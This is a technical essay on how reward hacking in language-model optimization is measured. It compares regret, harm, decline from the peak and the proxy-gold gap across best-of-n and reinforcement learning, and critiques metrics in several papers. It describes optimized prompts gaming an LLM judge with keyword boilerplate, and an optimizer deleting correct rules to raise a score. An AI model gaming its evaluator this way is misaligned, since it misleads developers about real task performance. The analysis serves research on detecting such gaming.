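An imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks all answers correctly, so drawing more samples never makes best-of-n worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four shapes the reward curve can take under best-of-n and similar methods, which choose among sampled answers without retraining the model.

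| Shape | Gold reward as optimization increases | Decline from the peak | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | None | None |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Everywhere past the peak | Only below the starting level |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Until the curve regains the starting level | Equal to the decline |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | From the first step | Equal to the decline |

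In immediate decline, the gold reward is highest at the start, so the decline from the peak equals the harm. The best choice is then not to optimize at all. Khalaf and colleagues draw the same conclusion for a proxy that is always at odds with the true reward.

For best-of-n, the covariance between gold reward and proxy-score percentile determines whether the curve starts by rising or falling. An answer's percentile u is its rank by proxy score among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Keeping the higher-scoring of two draws multiplies each answer's probability by 2u. The expected gold reward therefore changes by the average of (2u − 1) times the gold reward, which is twice the covariance. Best-of-2 is worse than the reference policy exactly when that covariance, averaged over prompts, is negative.

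This test closely resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' requirement that a proxy correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Their requirement uses the scores themselves instead of percentiles, so the two can disagree, but they usually agree. A proxy that makes the true reward decline immediately in best-of-n will therefore usually fail their requirement, in which case their definition does not count the resulting harm as reward hacking.

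Reinforcement learning may provide a real case. In a legal reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.440 to 0.333 over three early checkpoints while the proxy reward rose.

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that is too strong. According to it, a best-of-n curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, so a curve that had risen and then started to fall would never recover. The proof relies on a rule about how often an average can change sign as the weights shift. That rule requires the averaged function to stay fixed, but in the proof the function also changes with n.

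Four groups of answers are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the gold reward is 0 for the half of the answers with the lowest proxy scores, 1 for the next 40%, 0 for the next 9.9% and 1 for the top 0.1%. The average gold reward is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. Relative to n = 1, an experimenter who stopped at n = 45 would report a harm of 0.35, and one who continued to n = 1,000 would report a gain of 0.23.

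The conclusion does hold when the gold reward, plotted against the proxy percentile, itself has at most one turning point. That shape is plausible for a proxy that is accurate on ordinary answers and overrates one kind of extreme answer, but less so for a proxy with several unrelated errors at different score levels.

### Finding a peak in noisy data

Experimenters measure harm by comparing the first and last policies, which they can identify in advance. To measure decline, they first have to find the peak, and in noisy data, which point is highest depends partly on luck.

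Suppose that optimization has no effect, so the true curve is flat, and that the experimenters measure 20 checkpoints with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.1. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, as in the work of Gao and colleagues, measuring each checkpoint on 100 prompts gives this standard error. The largest of the 20 errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the apparent peak is on average about 0.19 too high. The final checkpoint's measured score is on average correct, so the experimenters will see an average decline of about 0.19 from the apparent peak to the final checkpoint.

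Evaluating more checkpoints increases the false decline, from an average of 0.15 with 10 checkpoints to 0.25 with 100. Evaluating more prompts reduces it, but slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

The realised gain has no such bias, because nobody chooses the starting policy for its score. Harm has a small bias, because its definition replaces every positive gain with zero and keeps the negative ones. On the same flat curve, the measured harm would average about 0.06. Reporting the realised gain with its sign and a margin of error avoids this bias.

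Wang and colleagues ran simulations to see how much the bias would affect their own experiment. With no true loss, taking the highest raw point gave an average decline of 0.09. They therefore averaged each point with its two neighbors, took the highest of these averages, and subtracted the mean of the last three points, which reduced the false decline to 0.02. The correction mattered because the declines they went on to measure were between 0.00 and 0.10, and the raw method could have produced most of that from noise. However, smoothing also flattens a real peak that lasts for only one or two checkpoints.

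Splitting the prompts into two halves removes the bias without smoothing. The experimenters use the first half to choose the checkpoint with the highest gold reward, and only the second half to measure the decline from that checkpoint to the final one. The errors that made the checkpoint look good on the first half do not carry over to the second, so if the curve is flat, the measured decline averages zero. Each half gives a noisier result because it has fewer prompts, but the experimenters can swap the halves, repeat the calculation and average the two answers. If there is a real peak, they will sometimes choose a checkpoint next to it, so this method tends to underestimate the decline slightly.

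Researchers still often take the peak and its height from the same data. Aouad and colleagues, for example, study how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, and define that gain as the highest point they observe on 128 prompts, for n up to 8,192. The bias is probably small in their case, because they compute every point on the curve from the same 8,192 answers per prompt, so neighboring points share most of their errors. The figure of 0.19 assumes independent errors, which fits reinforcement learning better, since each checkpoint generates new answers. Even there, using the same prompts throughout removes part of the noise, because an unusually hard set of prompts lowers every checkpoint's score by a similar amount.

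Splitting the prompts does not deal with variation between training runs. A policy's gold reward can actually rise and fall slightly from one checkpoint to the next, and both halves of the prompts will then show the same temporary high point. Experimenters can solve this by repeating the training with different random seeds, choosing the peak step from some of the runs, and measuring the decline from that step in the others.

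## The gap between the proxy score and the gold score

Regret, harm and the decline from the peak all compare one gold reward with another. Many researchers also report the proxy-gold gap, which compares a policy's proxy score with its gold score. If p is the gain in proxy reward since the start and g is the realised gain in gold reward, the gap is p − g. Gao and colleagues describe it as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward, and treat it as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy.

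The gap, p − g, measures how much the proxy score overstates the gain. A developer who saw only the proxy reward would expect a gain of p and get g. Regret is G − g, so it compares g with the achievable gain G instead of with p. The gap also doesn't show whether g is positive. A gap of 2 could come from a proxy gain of 3 and a gold gain of 1, or from a proxy gain of 1 and a gold loss of 1.

### A proxy whose only fault is noise

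Suppose the gold rewards of a model's answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error with the same distribution. This proxy has no bias towards any kind of answer.

The highest of 1,000 independent standard normal draws averages 3.24. The proxy reward is the sum of two such variables, gold reward and error, so its standard deviation is √2, and the answer that best-of-1,000 selects has an average proxy reward of √2 × 3.24 ≈ 4.58. Gold reward and error have the same variance, so on average each makes up half of that score. The gold gain is therefore 2.29, and the gap is the 2.29 that comes from error.

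Selecting on the gold reward would have given 3.24, so the regret is 3.24 − 2.29 = 0.95. There is no harm, because the selected answers are on average 2.29 standard deviations better than the reference policy's.

| | Best-of-10 | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 2.18 | 4.58 |
| Gold gain | 1.09 | 2.29 |
| Proxy-gold gap | 1.09 | 2.29 |
| Gain from selecting on gold | 1.54 | 3.24 |
| Regret | 0.45 | 0.95 |
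| Harm | 0 | 0 |

Going from 10 draws to 1,000 more than doubles the gap, the regret and the gold gain. The policy captures 71% of the achievable gain however many draws it takes. More draws always help here, so a growing gap is not evidence that optimization has gone too far.

Gao and colleagues give the general rule and call the effect regressional Goodhart. For normally distributed gold rewards and errors, an answer with proxy reward x has an expected gold reward of

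mean gold + (x − mean gold − mean error) × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(error)].

With equal variances the fraction is 1/2. If the error had a variance of 3, the fraction would be 1/4, and best-of-1,000 would have a proxy gain of 6.48, a gold gain of 1.62, a gap of 4.86 and a regret of 1.62. In this model the gap is always (1 + s) times the regret, where s is the proxy's standard deviation divided by that of the gold reward. Since s is greater than 1, treating the gap as regret overstates the regret by more than a factor of two.

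If the proxy's errors are independent of the gold reward, best-of-n can't cause harm, whatever the distribution of the errors. Among answers with the same error, those with a higher gold reward also have a higher proxy reward and are more likely to be selected, so selection can't lower the average gold reward. Heavy-tailed errors can shrink the gain toward zero as selection gets stricter, but Kwa and colleagues prove that gold reward keeps rising if extreme errors are rare enough and gold reward has no upper limit. They tested two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, though they acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

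In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward fell while proxy reward was still rising, which normally distributed noise can't produce. They attribute most of the fall to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the proxy is less reliable on them. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

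### The winner's curse

Statisticians call the overstatement in the noise example the winner's curse. The same effect makes the apparent peak of a noisy gold-reward curve too high. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate this curse from regret in experiments that compare several treatments, such as versions of a web page, and then adopt the one with the best results. They define three quantities:

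- The selective winner's curse is the winner's measured value minus its own true value.
- The global winner's curse is the winner's measured value minus the true value of the best option.
- Regret is the true value of the best option minus that of the winner.

The selective curse minus the global curse therefore equals regret. For best-of-1,000 in the noise example, the selective curse is the gap of 2.29 and the global curse is 4.58 − 3.24 = 1.34, so regret is 2.29 − 1.34 = 0.95.

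Regret depends only on which option is chosen, not on its estimated value, so making the estimate less biased does not necessarily improve the choice. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, when treatments differed only slightly, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value. This is the same kind of data-splitting that removes the bias from a measured decline. The uncorrected averages did best at minimizing regret because they use all the data to make the choice.

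Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found a similar separation when language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. The final score on those items exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. But the larger set led to better held-out results only on a question-classification task. On grade-school mathematics problems, the gap shrank but the model improved no more than it had with the smaller set.

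Noise alone can also cause harm in these loops. In best-of-n, the candidates come from the reference policy, so on average they are as good as it is. In the loops, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. Suppose a rewrite lowers true performance by e, and the measurement error is normal with a standard deviation of e. The program accepts the rewrite only when the error is greater than e, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53e, so the program records an average gain of 0.53e while true performance falls by e.

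### The dependence on units

Doubling every proxy reward in the noise example leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so best-of-1,000 selects the same answers and the gold gain stays at 2.29. But the proxy gain doubles to 9.17, and the gap rises from 2.29 to 6.88. Halving the proxy rewards instead reduces the gap to zero, while the regret stays at 0.95.

A different kind of error does change the policy. If v is the variance of the gold reward, w is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, the fraction of the proxy gain that is real becomes (v + c) / (v + w + 2c). Majka and El-Mhamdi derive this fraction for extreme proxy scores, assuming that v is greater than w, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, when v = 1, w = 4 and c = −1.5, the proxy tends to overrate bad answers and the fraction is −1/4. The proxy's variance is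 still 2 and the proxy gain is still 4.58, but gold reward falls by 1.15.

| Proxy used for best-of-1,000 | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gap | Regret | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold plus independent noise | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.95 | 0 |
| The same scores, doubled | 9.17 | 2.29 | 6.88 | 0.95 | 0 |
| The same scores, halved | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Gold doubled, no noise | 6.48 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |
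| Gold plus errors that favor bad answers | 4.58 | −1.15 | 5.73 | 4.39 | 1.15 |

The only harmful proxy in the table has a smaller gap than the doubled noisy proxy, which is harmless. A proxy that ranks perfectly can have a gap of 3.24, and one with a regret of 0.95 can have a gap of zero.

Researchers therefore have to put the two rewards on a common scale for the gap to be meaningful. Gao and colleagues did this by recalibrating the proxies after the experiments. A reward model turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that one is better, so a larger scale means more confident predictions. The proxies' training labels always marked the answer with the higher gold score as better, even when the gold model was nearly indifferent, which distorted the proxies' confidence. To correct this, they rescaled each proxy so that its predicted probabilities matched the gold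 model's as closely as possible on held-out pairs. Rescaling changed the gaps, but it could not affect which answers best-of-n had selected, and Gao and colleagues think it unlikely to matter for reinforcement learning.

Calibrating the proxy does not make the gap equal to regret. In the noise example, if the gold scores translate into preference probabilities in the standard way, recalibration would multiply the proxy by about 0.42. The gap for best-of-1,000 would then be about −0.35, with the proxy score below the gold score, but the regret would still be 0.95. Gao and colleagues suggest reading the difference between the slope of the proxy curve and the linear part of the gold curve as the amount of regressional Goodhart. This reading calls for caution because, in the noise model, rescaling the proxy can make that difference vanish without removing any noise.

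Scores also have arbitrary zero points, so the raw gap can be large before optimization begins. Wahi suggests subtracting the starting gap, to separate existing errors from those that optimization amplified, and also reporting both rewards separately. Measuring both rewards relative to the reference policy, as the definition p − g does, has the same effect as subtracting the starting gap.

The model with five possible answers shows how much the subtraction can matter. Wahi considers two proxies. The first overrates two rare answers, and the second gives 0.90 to answer a, which is worthless but makes up half of the starting policy's output. With unlimited draws, best-of-n always returns answer e under the first proxy and answer a under the second.

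| Unlimited best-of-n | Proxy that overrates rare answers | Proxy that overrates the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final raw gap | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Raw gap at the start | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| Gap counted from the start | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Harm | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The raw gaps are identical. Subtraction correctly shows that the second proxy was already far off at the start, but it also leaves the more harmful proxy with the smaller gap.

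*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures misalignment by the proxy's average absolute error. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel, so the measure is positive even for an unoptimized policy. In the noise example, it is 0.80 at the start, when the signed gap is zero.

Dividing by the starting value causes a worse problem. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model that had stayed close to its reference policy in an earlier round of training would be less prone to reward hacking later. Their "Goodhart gap" divides the proxy reward and the true reward, which was accuracy on mathematics problems, by the absolute value of their respective starting levels, then subtracts the second result from the first. In one run the gap was about −3 million. The formula adds about 0.00000012 to each denominator to prevent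 division by zero, so a model that got no problems right in the first evaluation and 36% right in a later one would have a gap of about that size. The figure may therefore reflect an improvement in accuracy.

Sahoo and colleagues add up the positive part of this gap over each run and call the total hacking damage. The total was 31.1 after the least conservative training, 43.0 after the middle setting and 145.8 after the most conservative. They conclude that conservative training makes later hacking worse. But the totals could differ this way even if accuracy never fell below its starting level in any run, so they are not evidence of harm.

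### Three comparisons in which the measures disagree

Gao and colleagues report the gap alongside gold reward and KL divergence, and in three of their comparisons the choice of measure changes the apparent result.

To study the effect of model size, Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy performed better overall but gained less gold reward between its start and its peak. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both policies, and their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The smaller gold gain alone would suggest that optimization works less well on larger models, perhaps because they are better at exploiting the proxy. The gap alone suggests that both policies exploited the proxy equally, which is how Gao and colleagues interpret the result. The position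 of the peaks alone would suggest that the same divergence budget suits both.

These findings are compatible. The larger policy had the same gap, p − g, but a smaller gold gain, so its proxy gain was also smaller by the same amount. It started from better answers and had less to gain on either score. The experiment does not show which policy had the larger regret, because that depends on how much each could have gained by optimizing the gold reward directly. If the larger policy's achievable gold gain was smaller by the same amount as its actual gold gain, the two regrets were equal.

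Another set of runs varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward but the same gold reward. The penalty therefore made reward hacking worse as measured by the gap, and Gao and colleagues cite the wider gap as their reason for leaving the penalty out of their other experiments. But the higher proxy reward came with no change in gold reward, so at equal divergence the penalty changed neither regret nor harm.

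A comparison after a fixed number of training steps could even have favored the penalty. A strong penalty eventually stops the policy from moving further away, so a run that would otherwise have gone far past its peak may stay near it. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n provide a third case where the measures conflict. At low proxy rewards, reinforcement learning had the wider gap because it needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward. It later peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. A developer would therefore choose best-of-n based on the early gap but reinforcement learning based on the peak. Reinforcement learning also looks inefficient because it uses far more KL divergence to reach a given gold reward.

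Reinforcement learning and best-of-n started from the same reference policy, so against any common benchmark, their regrets at the peak differ by exactly the difference in gold reward. Reinforcement learning has the lower regret there, but that is only useful to a developer who can find the peak. A developer who has no gold score to check against, and so has to stop at a low proxy reward, would have done better with best-of-n.

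### A prompt edit and a "Regret Gap"

The gap can also be large when task performance does not change at all. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a model that reviewed contracts for violations of company policy, and a judge that compared the model's explanations with those of human reviewers. An optimizer changed the model's prompt so that it opened every explanation with a stock passage full of the judge's preferred keywords. This edit raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%.

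The pass rate, which is the proxy score, rose by 56.9 percentage points. If the gold score is the model's precision at identifying defects, which did not change, then the realised gain and the harm are both zero, and the regret is the whole achievable gain, however large that was. The gap between the two scores is 56.9 points only if a point of pass rate is worth a point of precision, and the case provides no basis for assuming that.

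The figures are also rough. Wahi reports single runs, and each set of cases with separately judged explanations has at most 19 cases. No single denominator up to 19 gives both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the judge scored a different number of explanations before and after the edit, unless the rates pool several sets. A change this large is unlikely to be noise, but its exact size is unreliable.

In another of these systems, the score rose while actual performance fell. A software error had reversed some of the human labels, so contracts lacking required tax clauses counted as compliant. The reviewing model correctly reported the missing clauses, and the evaluation marked those reports as mistakes. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which made the model worse at a task it had been doing correctly. Wahi gives no figures for the loss. The score rose in both cases, and only a separate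 check of the task could distinguish the harmless edit from the harmful one.

In *Better Call Reward*, the legal reasoning study, a measure with regret in its name is in fact a version of the proxy-gold gap. The researchers trained a model on a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. Their "Regret Gap" at a given point in training is

(proxy reward now − proxy reward at the start) − α × (true reward now − true reward at the start).

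The constant α converts true reward into units of proxy reward. The researchers estimate it from the first tenth of training, as the slope of a line that predicts proxy reward from true reward. The formula contains no optimal policy or other benchmark, so it can't show how much better the model could have done. If true reward never moved, the "Regret Gap" would equal the entire proxy gain, whether the achievable gain was large or zero. The gap was 1.097 at the end of training, which the researchers interpret as about 1.1 units of proxy reward without a matching gain in true reward. That is a sensible reading of a gap, but it doesn't mean a better policy would have earned 1.1 more.

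The conversion is doubtful because it assumes that the two rewards rise together during the first tenth of training. At three checkpoints in that period, accuracy fell while proxy reward rose. If the estimated slope were negative, a later improvement in true reward would increase the "Regret Gap".

The true reward is also a poor measure of harm in this study. It is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one, so a model that stops answering scores the same as one that guesses at random. The true reward stayed near zero during training, even as the model gave fewer answers and its accuracy on held-out questions fell sharply. The "Regret Gap" rose because the proxy reward rose, and it would have risen in much the same way if accuracy had not changed.

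## The gap to a policy trained on the gold reward

To calculate regret, experimenters need to know how much gold reward a policy could have earned. Nobody can compute the best possible policy for a language model, so experimenters usually use a policy trained on the gold reward as the benchmark.

### A ratio in place of the unknown optimum

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define regret in one way and estimate it in another. The definition covers every policy within a divergence budget. If J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest average gold rewards among those policies, the regret of a policy π is

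[J_max − J(π)] / (J_max − J_min).

This is 0 for the best policy within the budget and 1 for the worst. The starting policy falls in between, at a point that depends on J_min.

Computing this would require finding the best and worst policies and controlling the divergence exactly. Wen and colleagues instead optimize one policy on the proxy and another on the gold reward, with the same settings, and calculate what they call the normalised drop ratio:

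[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)] = g / G,

where π* is the gold-trained policy. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. It is the share of the achievable gain that the policy captured, and 1 minus the ratio is the regret as a share of the achievable gain.

The table shows the results of both formulas for the runs that start at 0 and end at 0.4 or −0.3. The best policy earns 1.6, and the worst earns either −2.4 or −0.8.

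| Policy | Regret if the worst earns −2.4 | Regret if the worst earns −0.8 | Normalised drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-trained, 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Run ending at 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Starting policy, 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Run ending at −0.3 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |

Under the theoretical formula, a regret of 0.48 corresponds to harm in one column, even though a higher regret of 0.50 corresponds to improvement in the other. The ratio, by contrast, is negative exactly when there is harm, provided that the gold-trained policy improved on the starting policy, which makes G positive.

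That condition needs checking, because if the gold-trained policy ended at −0.1 and the proxy-trained policy at −0.3, the ratio would be 3, which would wrongly suggest that proxy training had worked very well. A small positive G also produces extreme values. With a G of 0.05, a loss of 0.3 gives a ratio of −6. Wen and colleagues saw more extreme ratios with PPO than with best-of-n, but the ratios alone do not show whether the cause was large losses or small achievable gains. Reporting g and G alongside the ratio would show which it was.

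The same settings also do not always produce the same divergence from the initial policy. They do for best-of-n, where both policies use the same n, but Wen and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero for PPO, so the two policies could diverge by different amounts.

Even best-of-n guided by the gold reward falls slightly short of the theoretical optimum. Wen and colleagues used n = 1,280, which gives a divergence of about 6.2 nats. If gold rewards are normally distributed, choosing the answer with the highest gold reward raises that reward by 3.31 standard deviations on average. The best policy at the same divergence, which reweights answers by an exponential function of their gold reward, raises it by 3.51. The benchmark's gain is therefore about 6% below the optimum.

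### Whether accuracy predicts regret

Training a policy on every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually judge reward models by their accuracy, the share of held-out answer pairs on which the reward model prefers the answer labeled as better. Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts the normalised drop ratio.

The experiment used ten reward models trained from the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, each with a different share of the preference labels flipped. Each optimizer then trained one policy on each reward model. Every reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs from only ten policies per optimizer. A policy is the benchmark when the reward model it was trained on is gold, and a proxy-trained policy when any other model is gold.

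This is efficient, but the 90 pairs are far from independent. In half of them, the proxy was trained on cleaner labels than the gold model. Swapping which of two models is gold also doesn't change how often they agree, but it can change the ratio, and accuracy can't predict that difference.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the ratio, computed on rankings instead of values, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues describe the relationship as weakly positive and stress that reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different regrets. The PPO figure is uncertain, since the correlation was 0.48 at zero penalty in a supplementary comparison of KL penalties with the same reward models.

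Random label flips may also make accuracy look like a better predictor of regret than it is. Accuracy predicted regret less well when the reward models differed in how much training data they had than when they differed in size.

The noise example from the previous section shows what accuracy can predict in principle. There, best-of-n captures a share ρ of the achievable gain for any n, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and gold rewards. The proxy's accuracy on random pairs of answers is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. (Wen and colleagues solve an equivalent relationship numerically, but it has this exact form.) It follows that

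normalised drop ratio = sin[π × (accuracy − 1/2)].

An accuracy of 60% gives a ratio of 0.31, 75% gives 0.71 and 90% gives 0.95. With this kind of noise, accuracy completely determines regret, and there is never any harm. Harm can only come from other kinds of error, and accuracy does not measure which kinds are present.

Wen and colleagues found signs of such errors. When the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n became stronger. It fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, even though some proxy-gold pairs had similar accuracy in the two cases.

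### Whether accuracy predicts harm

A correlation of 0.75 across all 90 pairs does not show whether accuracy would predict harm equally well. Subtracting 0.5 from every ratio would turn many improvements into harm without changing the rankings, so the correlation would still be 0.75.

Accuracy can also rank most proxies correctly and still fail to flag a harmful one. Suppose one of ten proxies does harm, and accuracy puts the other nine in the right order but ranks the harmful one above five of them. The Spearman correlation is then 0.82, higher than either of Wen's figures, yet a developer who rejected the less accurate half would keep the harmful proxy. A better test would separate the pairs with negative ratios from the rest and count how often the harmful proxy in a comparison is the less accurate one. Wen and colleagues calculated the ratio for every pair, so they could run this test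 without training anything new.

In one simple case, accuracy does determine harm. Suppose answers are either correct or incorrect, and best-of-2 chooses between two draws. The choice matters only when one is correct and the other is not. The proxy then picks the correct answer with a probability equal to its accuracy, compared with 1/2 for a random choice, so

gain = (accuracy − 1/2) × share of pairs with one correct answer.

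Best-of-2 therefore does harm exactly when accuracy on such pairs is below 50%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) reports accuracy on pairs of this type in five subjects. internLM2-7B-Reward averaged 60% but scored only 44% on programming. If half of all pairs contained one correct answer, using it for best-of-2 would lower the share of correct programs by three percentage points, even though its average accuracy is above 50%.

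Frick and colleagues track the share of correct selections as the number of draws rises from 1 to 32. One of their measures is the squared difference between the score of the selected answer and that of the best answer available. Scores are 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing, and the average is exactly the regret against selection by the gold score. They also report the curve's peak and its endpoint, and the difference between them is the decline from the peak. Comparing the endpoint with the score for a single draw would also measure the harm.

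Frick and colleagues also tested reward models by training language models with them and entering those language models in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, a popular accuracy benchmark, were associated with worse results in these votes. Votes between trained models show which has the lower regret, but detecting harm requires a comparison with the starting model.

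*RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to that benchmark, found instead that very low scores roughly predicted poor PPO results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Those results are for the best intermediate checkpoint over a range of training settings, so they compare peak performance. Two reward models whose policies reach the same peak could still differ in how far those policies fall afterwards, and one of them could end in harm.

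More accurate judges can train worse policies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models to judge which of two stories was better. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but in seven of eight settings the policies they trained peaked at a lower gold rating. The peaks differed by an average of 126 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players.

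Raychev and colleagues compare policies within each setting, so the difference in gold rating between two policies is also their difference in regret, whichever benchmark is used. Policies trained by the reasoning judges fell an average of 130 points from their peak gold ratings, compared with 60 for policies trained by the other judges. The two kinds of judge differed in both training method and answer format, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the larger drop.

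How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the outcome chosen. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 ways of building an accuracy test for reward models in mathematics. Its main outcome was a version of the proxy-gold gap, calculated as the area between the proxy and gold curves divided by the area under the gold curve. One test explained nearly 90% of the variation in this measure and 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the latter. A test chosen because it predicts the gap may therefore not be the best predictor of final performance, let alone of harm.

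### Regret and harm in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues report enough results to calculate regret and harm separately in four environments. One is the traffic simulator. The second is a pandemic simulator, in which the policy sets lockdown restrictions and the proxy leaves out their political cost. The third is a glucose simulator, in which the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The fourth is a small gridworld, in which a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

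In the pandemic simulator, the base policy imitates a mixture of real and hand-written government strategies. The table uses the median true reward over five training runs. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Policy trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |
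| Achievable gain | 1.35 | 9.61 | 29.2 | 2.68 |
| **Proxy without regularization** | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Regret | 56.45 | 26.92 | 555.6 | 6.19 |
| Harm | 55.10 | 17.31 | 526.4 | 3.51 |
| **Best regularized policy** | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Regret | 0.22 | 7.59 | 4.2 | −0.63 |
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of achievable gain captured | 84% | 21% | 86% | 124% |

Without regularization, optimizing the proxy did harm in every environment. In traffic, harm accounts for 98% of the regret, so almost none of it comes from failing to improve on human driving. In the pandemic simulator, harm accounts for 64%, and the other 36% is gain that the policy failed to achieve.

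The normalised drop ratio for these policies is about −41 in traffic, −18 in glucose, −1.8 in the pandemic simulator and −1.3 in the gridworld. Traffic looks worst partly because the achievable gain there was so small. Dividing by that gain makes environments comparable, but the resulting ratio does not measure how serious the harm was.

Regularization, which penalizes a policy for moving away from the base policy, removed the harm in all four environments. Regret was still much higher in the pandemic environment than in the others, because the best regularized policy there captured only 21% of the achievable gain.

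Part of that regret may come from the penalty instead of the proxy, because the regularized policy is penalized for departing from what governments did and the policy trained on the true reward is not. Training a second benchmark policy on the true reward with the same penalty would separate the two causes.

The regularized results also look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method, and the table reports only the best of their six methods. In traffic, the winning method had a median true reward of −54.35 at a quarter of its best strength, nearly as bad as with no regularization. A developer without access to the true reward could easily choose a penalty that weak.

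The fifth environment was a language model. Its average gold reward started at 16.37 and fell to 9.16 without regularization, a harm of 7.21. The best regularized policy reached 16.94, a gain of 0.57. Neither policy's regret is known, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on the gold reward.

### When the benchmark fails

The negative regret in the gridworld means that a policy trained on the faulty proxy beat the policy trained on the true reward. Optimizing the true reward does not guarantee finding the best policy, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe the policy trained on it as an upper bound on performance. The gap of 0.63 is unlikely to be noise, because the standard deviation across training runs is only about 0.1 for each policy.

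The base policy may explain this result, though nobody has tested that explanation. Laidlaw and colleagues made the base policy by training a policy on the true reward and then replacing 10% of its actions with random ones, so regularizing toward it gave the proxy-trained policy indirect information about the true reward. Training started from the base policy in the other three environments but not in the gridworld, so the benchmark policy there had to learn from scratch what the regularized policy could partly copy.

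A simple fix is to use the highest gold reward that any policy reached as the benchmark. In the gridworld, this raises the achievable gain to 3.31. The best regularized policy then has zero regret, the policy trained on the true reward has a regret of 0.63, and the harm figures do not change. Regret measured this way is still only a lower limit on the shortfall from the best possible policy, since a policy better than any tested may exist. Picking the highest of many noisy results also biases the benchmark upward, just as picking the peak of a noisy curve does.

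Language models have the opposite problem, in that a policy trained on the gold reward can score too high. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train one because they found that the gold model "could be hacked with enough optimization pressure". The gold model had 8 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the proxy, so size alone did not make it safe to optimize.

If a gold-trained policy exploits the gold model's errors, its score overstates the achievable gain. Suppose the benchmark earns 1.6, but 0.5 of that comes from exploiting those errors. The run that ends at 0.4 then has a measured regret of 1.2, but a better method could have recovered at most 0.7 of it if the rest of the scores are accurate. The PPO benchmarks of Wen and colleagues are vulnerable to this problem because they were trained without a KL penalty against reward models with 8 billion parameters.

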